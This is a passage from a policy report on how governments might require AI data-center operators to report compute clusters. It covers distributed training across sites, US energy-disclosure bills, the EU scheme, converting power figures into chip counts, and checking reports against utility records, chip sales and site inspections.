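5. A second training algorithm, the "outer optimizer", applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. It also carries over some of the direction from earlier rounds, known as momentum.
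6. Every site receives the resulting parameters and begins the next round.

For *n* sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (θ_start − θ_site)

where θ_start is the list of parameters at the start of the round and θ_site is a site's list at the end. The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ_start, which gives the plain average of all the copies. Momentum makes the step larger when successive rounds point the same way.

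Douillard, Feng and colleagues matched the quality of conventional training using eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less. Their largest model had only about 400 million parameters, so the experiment did not show whether the method would work at the scale of commercial models.

Each site still needs a full copy of the model, so the method cannot train a very large model on a collection of single chips. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which holds the parameters and the training algorithm's running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 trillion bytes at every site, the memory of about 200 H100s.

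### Results since 2025

Later work has reduced the amount of data further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), by Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak load on the network. They continue training while the data is in transit, and they send the differences at 4 bits per number. On models with billions of parameters, the method reached similar quality to conventional training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

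In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models of different sizes, up to 10 billion parameters. Adding more separate copies of the model made the result somewhat worse, but this effect shrank as the models got larger. If that pattern continues, the method will reduce quality less for frontier developers than for researchers with small models. But a trillion-parameter model would be a hundred times the size of the largest one in the study, and the pattern may not hold that far.

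In 2026, Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a version of DiLoCo in which one slow or broken site does not delay the others. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At 16 bits per number, an update for a model of that size is 192 billion bits, which a 5 Gbit/s line can send in about 38 seconds.

These results weaken the case for using network speed to decide which sites belong together. One model was trained across four regions over links at most a twentieth as fast as the order required within a cluster. The 2024 proposal dropped the location condition, but its higher network speed threshold would have excluded this arrangement if those were the only links between the regions.

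Distance also reduces efficiency too little to serve as a safeguard. At 40% utilization, the two sites in the example would take 24 days to perform 10^26 operations together. If infrequent exchanges wasted a tenth of their work, they would take 27 days. Either site alone would take 48 days, so a government that wants to know about every cluster capable of such a run has reason to ask about each site even if the two never work together.

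### Companies that join their own campuses

Large developers don't necessarily need DiLoCo, because they can pay for fast lines between their sites. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes training on several groups, or pods, of 8,960 chips each, spread over multiple data centers. It calls the training "synchronous", meaning the pods exchanged updates at every step. Google had already used several data centers to train the largest of its first Gemini models in 2023.

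By Google's specifications, one of these pods peaks at about 4.1 × 10^18 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4% of the order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s. It would take 25 pods to pass the threshold. Google did not publish the number of pods, so outsiders can't tell whether the Gemini 2.5 machines would have passed it, together or in any one building.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model across multiple data centers. This appears to be the largest documented training run of its kind. Epoch AI places the training at a Microsoft facility in Arizona, so the "data centers" may have been neighboring buildings. The order might have treated them as separate clusters.

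In November 2025, Microsoft announced a much longer connection, a dedicated fiber network joining its new AI data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 1,100 kilometers away. Microsoft said the sites would work together as an "AI superfactory" and could train a single model. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft built the sites for this purpose, but Microsoft did not identify a finished model that both had trained.

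The largest sites each exceed 10^20 OP/s alone, so the aggregation rule affects only what their reports show. A registry that lists two campuses separately gives the right total, but an official would not know from it that the campuses can work together on one model.

### Volunteers and small firms

Other projects join machines that belong to many owners, often over ordinary internet connections. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model with a version of DiLoCo. Thirty independent providers contributed machines, and up to 14 servers on three continents worked at once. The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing rather than waiting for the network.

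The largest documented run of this kind appears to be *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. An uncompressed update would take more than three hours to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection, so participants sent only a small part of each update.

The training compute figures for the first two models in this table are calculated using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The range for GPT-4.5 is based on Epoch AI's estimates.

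| Run | Machines | Training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers on three continents | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants' servers, joined over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Multiple data centers | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 | 120% to 560% |

GPT-4.5 therefore took at least 250 times as many operations as Covenant-72B. The difference in hardware is larger. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s, eight per server, which is about 0.1% of the order's cluster threshold. At 40% utilization, 112 H100s would need about 72 years to perform 10^26 operations.

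The second pooled training run was eight times the size of the first and came about 15 months later. At that rate, a volunteer project would reach 10^26 operations in 2029, but two runs are a very weak basis for a forecast, and each further increase requires organizers to find many more people with expensive chips.

For now, these projects are a poor reason to write a complicated aggregation rule. None of the four texts would have required the INTELLECT-1 participants to report a cluster because of the project's size. A rule that did would have been hard to apply, because no participant possessed the whole system, the participants changed during the run, and some of the machines were outside the United States. Only a trigger as low as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty would clearly cover such a group.

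### Which machines should count together?

One remedy is to add up the computing capacity of all of a company's sites, whether or not they share a network. The company in the example would have 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s and would have to report. It could check this from its own inventory, without measuring links or deciding whether two jobs count as one.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule took a similar approach. According to Mondaq, its 75% condition applied to all of a company's controlled chips, and its exception for small orders applied to each recipient's yearly total, rather than to any one cluster.

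The disadvantage of a company total is that it includes machines that will never work together. A cloud company with 21 sites of 5,000 H100s would pass 10^20 OP/s, even if every site served different customers. That matters little if the company only has to report an inventory, but more if passing the threshold also brings customer checks or a license requirement. A law would also need to count subsidiaries as part of their parent company, or the total would depend on how the company was organized.

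A company total doesn't help when separate companies own the sites. If two firms each owned one of the sites in the example and trained a model together, both would be below the threshold.

Counting by shared workload, as the export rule does, would cover this joint project. It also comes closest to measuring how much computing power can go into one model, which is what a government wants to know. But workloads change from week to week, while buildings and chips mostly stay where they are. Two sites might train a model together in March and serve unrelated customers in April. Unless the law specified a period, the operators would not know whether to report one cluster or two. They may also be unable to tell that a tenant is combining their machines with another provider's.

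A shared-workload test suits a license requirement better than it suits an inventory, because BIS wants to limit how much computing power particular customers can reach, and an operator has to examine those customers anyway. Morrison Foerster calls how to add up linked sites a key issue for public comments. BIS could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating whether a data center must meet every part of the definition and whether backup copies alone are enough to link two sites.

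The remaining option is to count chips. Every owner of more than a modest number of chips would report how many it has and where they are, and the government would add up the totals without having to define a cluster. The export rule's monthly reports already work this way for shipments to five countries. The two firms with a joint project would each report about 60,600 H100s.

The cost of reporting depends almost entirely on the minimum computing power at which the duty applies. If the minimum were 30,000 H100s, or about 3 × 10^19 OP/s, the duty would fall mostly on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. But a list of chips alone would not show which sites can train a model together.

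The best reporting duty would probably combine a company total with a list of sites. An operator would have to report once its machines together reached the threshold, or once any single site passed about 3 × 10^19 OP/s. It would then list every site above a small minimum, such as 10^18 OP/s (about 1,000 H100s), and state which of them it had used for the same training run since its last report. The company in the example would list two sites of 6 × 10^19 OP/s each and note that it had used both to train one model. If two firms each owned one of the sites, both would have to report because each site exceeds the single-site limit, and each could report the joint run without measuring the speed of the connection between the sites.

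## Can energy reports and outside observation replace or check compute reports?

Lawmakers now mostly want data centers to report their electricity and water use, not their computing power. If a government knew how much electricity every large site used, it might be able to work out the size of the clusters inside, which could make a separate duty to report them unnecessary.

### The energy and environmental reporting bills

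The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183 and S. 4727), the bill that refers to "connected" sites, would require operators of AI data centers over 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. A 2024 version would only have set up a voluntary system, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the Senate text, the EPA would write guidelines for reporting electricity use and capacity, on-site generation, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The list doesn't include the number of chips or their speed.

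It does mention "performance per watt", which could come close. If the EPA defined this as peak OP/s per watt of a site's capacity, at a stated precision, anyone could multiply it by that capacity to get the cluster's size in OP/s. But the EPA might instead count user requests or completed tasks, which are poor measures of training capacity. The bill leaves the choice to the agency and sets no deadline. Operators could also try to keep the figure off the EPA's public website, because the bill exempts confidential business information.

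Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would produce better evidence. It covers any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does AI work, except those that serve only the federal government. The operator would file estimates 180 days before opening and then a report every year, with:

- the electricity contracted for or consumed in each month;
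- the year's peak demand in megawatts;
- the share of electricity from each kind of on-site generation;
- the site's power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment;
- the type and capacity of its backup power.

The peak is the most useful of these for estimating a cluster's size. The monthly figure is less reliable because the bill's wording, "contracted for or consumed", doesn't make clear which of the two a company must report, and a company may contract for far more electricity than it needs in its first year.

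Warner's bill would also override confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and agencies could ask electric utilities for their own records. An operator that knowingly filed a false report could face a fine of up to $100,000 a day. The Environmental Impacts Act provides for a fine only when an operator has filed nothing for six months after the due date, so a company that filed a false report on time might not be fined.

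Senator Dick Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) has the same 25-megawatt threshold and would add five-year projections of energy use, but the public would see only combined figures.

The U.S. House's *Data Center Transparency Act* (2026) requires the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, to collect each data center's energy use every six months and publish totals by state. It has no size threshold and sets no penalty for operators that don't respond. A Senate bill of the same name, from John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester, would apply only to large data centers, KSL reports.

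All these bills will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes them. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for data center legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The federal survey

The EIA may collect much of this information anyway. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt can power about 780 H100 chips and their servers. The agency expects about 1,400 responses. Each would take 8.7 hours, far less than the 83 hours or more per quarter that BIS's proposed reports on models and clusters would have taken.

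The proposal doesn't say whether companies must answer. In April the agency had told Congress that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The questions aren't public yet, but the agency's earlier voluntary pilot surveys included questions about servers and cooling systems (EIA, 2026).

Even a mandatory survey would be hard to use as a check on compute reports. The EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality statute and publish only combined figures. The statute generally limits them to statistical uses, so BIS could not count on getting an operator's answers to test a report it doubted.

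Form 861, the EIA's regular survey of the electricity industry, may be an easier source to use. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an infrastructure permitting law, requires the EIA to add computing sites to the form, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. President Trump signed the law on December 3, according to Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026). Utilities file Form 861, so its figures would not depend on what data center operators choose to report.

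### The European scheme

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 already requires yearly reports from operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is enough for about 390 H100s. The reports cover energy and water use, floor area, temperatures, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic.

Unlike the US bills, the regulation also covers computing capacity, with one indicator for storage and another for servers. The server indicator relies on a standard test of a server's processor, memory and storage. The test was not designed for the matrix circuits of AI chips, so officials can't convert the result into OP/s. A building full of H100s might score little better than one full of ordinary servers with similar processors.

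The public can see totals for each country and for the EU, but the figures for individual sites are confidential. By the European Commission's count, only about a third of eligible data centers reported in the first round. The EU's reporting threshold is low enough to include every important AI cluster, but the reports lack the one number that would identify those clusters.

### Converting megawatts into chips

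A simple conversion assumes that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling:

50,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 35,700 chips

35,700 chips × 989.5 × 10^12 OP/s ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 OP/s

At 16 bits, this is about a third of the threshold in Executive Order 14110 and close to the lower threshold of 3 × 10^19 OP/s, which would cover 90-day training runs.

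The 1.4-kilowatt assumption is reasonable. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and other equipment add 10%, the total is 1.4 kilowatts. At a less efficient site where they add 30%, the total is about 1.66 kilowatts, and 50 megawatts supports only about 30,000 chips. The clusters of 100,000 H100s in the dataset by Pilz and colleagues also come to just over 1.4 kilowatts per chip, but this is weaker evidence because researchers often estimate a cluster's power from its chips.

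The type of chip matters much more. The table below applies the same method to four NVIDIA chips. Its power figures are rounded, and the H20 figure is a rough guess based on that chip's lower power.

| Chip | Kilowatts per chip, with servers and cooling | Chips in 50 megawatts | Peak at 16-bit (OP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.9 | 55,600 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| H20 (made for China) | 1.0 | 50,000 | 0.7 × 10^19 |
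| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 35,700 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| B200 (in use at many current sites) | 2.0 | 25,000 | 6.2 × 10^19 |

Two 50-megawatt buildings can therefore differ in computing power by a factor of more than eight. At 8 bits, the B200 site reaches 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, which exceeds the order's threshold.

A fixed threshold in megawatts also allows more unreported computing capacity as chips improve. A cluster with a capacity of 3 × 10^19 OP/s needs about 42 megawatts with H100s but only 24 with B200s. If a government wants to know about clusters of that size, Warner's threshold of 25 megawatts already suits current chips better than the 50 megawatts in the Environmental Impacts Act.

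The conversion also assumes that all the power goes to AI. A separate tax section of Warner's bill treats a building as an AI data center if at least 20% of it is used for AI. If a 50-megawatt site used only a fifth of its power for AI, it would have about 7,100 H100s. The Environmental Impacts Act sets no minimum share, so an operator with a 60-megawatt site and one hall of AI chips might also have to report.

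Power is a reasonable way to decide who has to report, because operators know their power figures and officials can check them with the utility. But it is a poor substitute for the computing figure. The simplest improvement would be to add two lines to an energy report, for the type and number of AI chips. The government could then calculate OP/s or TPP at any numerical precision.

### Estimating capacity from outside

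Researchers can estimate a site's capacity without any report from its owner. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database, the source of most recent figures on the largest sites, relies on satellite images, permits and company announcements. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or local government records.
2. They compare satellite images from different dates to see which buildings are finished.
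3. They identify the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, and count the units and their fans.
4. They estimate how much heat this equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the building can use.
5. They compare the result with permits for generators, electrical equipment and the owner's own statements.
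6. They convert power into computing capacity, based on the chips that the site is known or expected to have.

The fourth step is the weakest. Two fans of the same size can run at different speeds, and a site may have spare cooling units. Epoch AI acknowledges that an estimate based on fans alone can be off by about a factor of two.

If researchers estimate a site's power at 120 megawatts from its cooling equipment, the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 240. If they also don't know whether the building has H100s or B200s, its computing capacity could be between 4 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 OP/s. A permit that lists the site's electrical capacity would remove much of this uncertainty, and a company statement about its chips would remove much of the rest. Estimates for famous sites are therefore a good deal better than in this example.

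A Harvard-led study shows how much outsiders can miss across many sites. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* reports that the researchers found the locations and building footprints of 403 very large US data centers and estimated that the sites used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 23 megawatts each. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives the range as 68 to 99 terawatt-hours.

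In Virginia, the sites in the study accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, says data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages cover different sales and somewhat different periods, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the study missed. The estimate is still probably an undercount, as Grist says, because the researchers included only very large sites that they could verify and left out data centers that run on their own off-grid gas plants.

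Epoch AI also covers only part of the world's AI computing capacity, an estimated 45%. It focuses on the largest sites, which are easier to find. A company that fills part of an existing building with AI chips is much harder to detect than one that builds a new campus.

Outsiders may also lose access to some of the records they use. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers* reports that the EPA plans to let states stop seeking public comment on permits for "minor" sources of air pollution, a category that includes data centers. Officials would still have the permits, but researchers might no longer see the applications.

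A legal duty to report would add the least information at a site like Colossus 2, where the location and approximate power are public. Even there, the operator could give a count of the chips instead of an estimate, and say how they are networked and who rents them. The duty would add much more at sites that outsiders have missed or can't measure. It would also make someone legally responsible for the information reported.

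Operators are more willing to give this information to officials than to the public. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, audited more than 400 data center projects on the governor's orders, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Companies answered for 95% of the projects but agreed to publication for only six. An ERCOT official thought they might be worried about revealing exact locations, and ERCOT now plans to identify locations only by county. This worry is hard to believe for the largest campuses, which anyone can find in satellite images, but more plausible for a cluster in an unmarked building.

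### Checking a report against power records

Suppose an operator reports 50,000 H100s at one site. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about 70 megawatts at full load. If the utility's records show a peak of 110 megawatts, the extra 40 megawatts could supply about 28,600 more H100s, or it could supply web servers or a cryptocurrency mine at the same site. If the peak is only 30 megawatts, many of the reported chips are probably switched off, idle or somewhere else. Neither result proves that the report is false, but an official can use either one to decide what to ask the operator.

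This check could miss a chip upgrade. If the operator replaced its 50,000 H100s with 35,000 B200s and didn't update its report, the site would still need about 70 megawatts, but its computing capacity would rise from 4.9 × 10^19 to 8.7 × 10^19 OP/s.

Power records can also help find operators that haven't reported at all. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets, has approved a plan for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The plan applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A regulator could compare the registry with its list of reported clusters and contact the owners of any data center that appears only in the registry. Sites below 50 megawatts would not appear, even though one with 49 megawatts of B200s can exceed 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits.

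Data centers that make their own electricity are a growing problem. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that developers facing long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. It estimates that the plants announced in the US would add emissions equal to 10% of the country's 2025 power-sector emissions if companies build and run them all. A site that gets all its power this way has no electricity bill to compare with its report. Officials could look at air permits and gas deliveries instead, though a permit only shows what a plant is allowed to burn.

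### Checking chip sales

Equipment sales are already a standard source for estimating national electricity use by data centers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated demand from shipments of computing equipment, the yearly power use of each type of device and simulations of cooling systems. Its main estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. A regulator could similarly use sales to check cluster reports. If manufacturers sold three million AI chips for use in the United States and operators reported 2.4 million, the regulator would have to account for the other 600,000, many of which might be in clusters too small to report.

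A regulator could learn more by comparing an operator's report with its suppliers' deliveries, much as it could compare the report with the chip owner's. Monthly reports like those the export rule requires for five countries would make this easier, but BIS does not receive them for ordinary domestic sales. The regulator would also need to know the final buyer, because server makers, leasing firms and resellers may all handle the same chips.

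Sales records, like purchase notices, miss the chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centers. The regulator could ask the factory how many it made, but factories are often abroad and beyond the reach of a US reporting law. Sales records would also miss secondhand and smuggled chips.

### Inspecting a site

Inspectors can check details that utilities and sellers can't see, including the type of chip in each server and the cables between servers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would allow inspections. Neither Warner's bill nor the Environmental Impacts Act expressly provides for them, although the Environmental Impacts Act requires each report to include enough detail for the EPA to verify it.

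An inspector wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator lists 100,000 serial numbers and 5% of the chips are not there. If the inspector chooses 60 numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Checking a sample of chips from the operator's list works well against an operator that exaggerates. The greater concern is an operator that has more chips than it reports, and a sample would never reveal the extra ones. Inspectors would have to walk through the building and count the chips. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks. A small team could count those in a day or two if the operator gave it access to every hall.

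Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, and a chip count is accurate only for the day it is made. Visits also take up operators' time and raise security concerns, particularly where several tenants share a building. It would be reasonable to compare every report with power and sales records, and to inspect mainly the sites where the figures don't match. A few random inspections would still be necessary, because an operator that replaced its chips without using more power could pass the electricity check every year.
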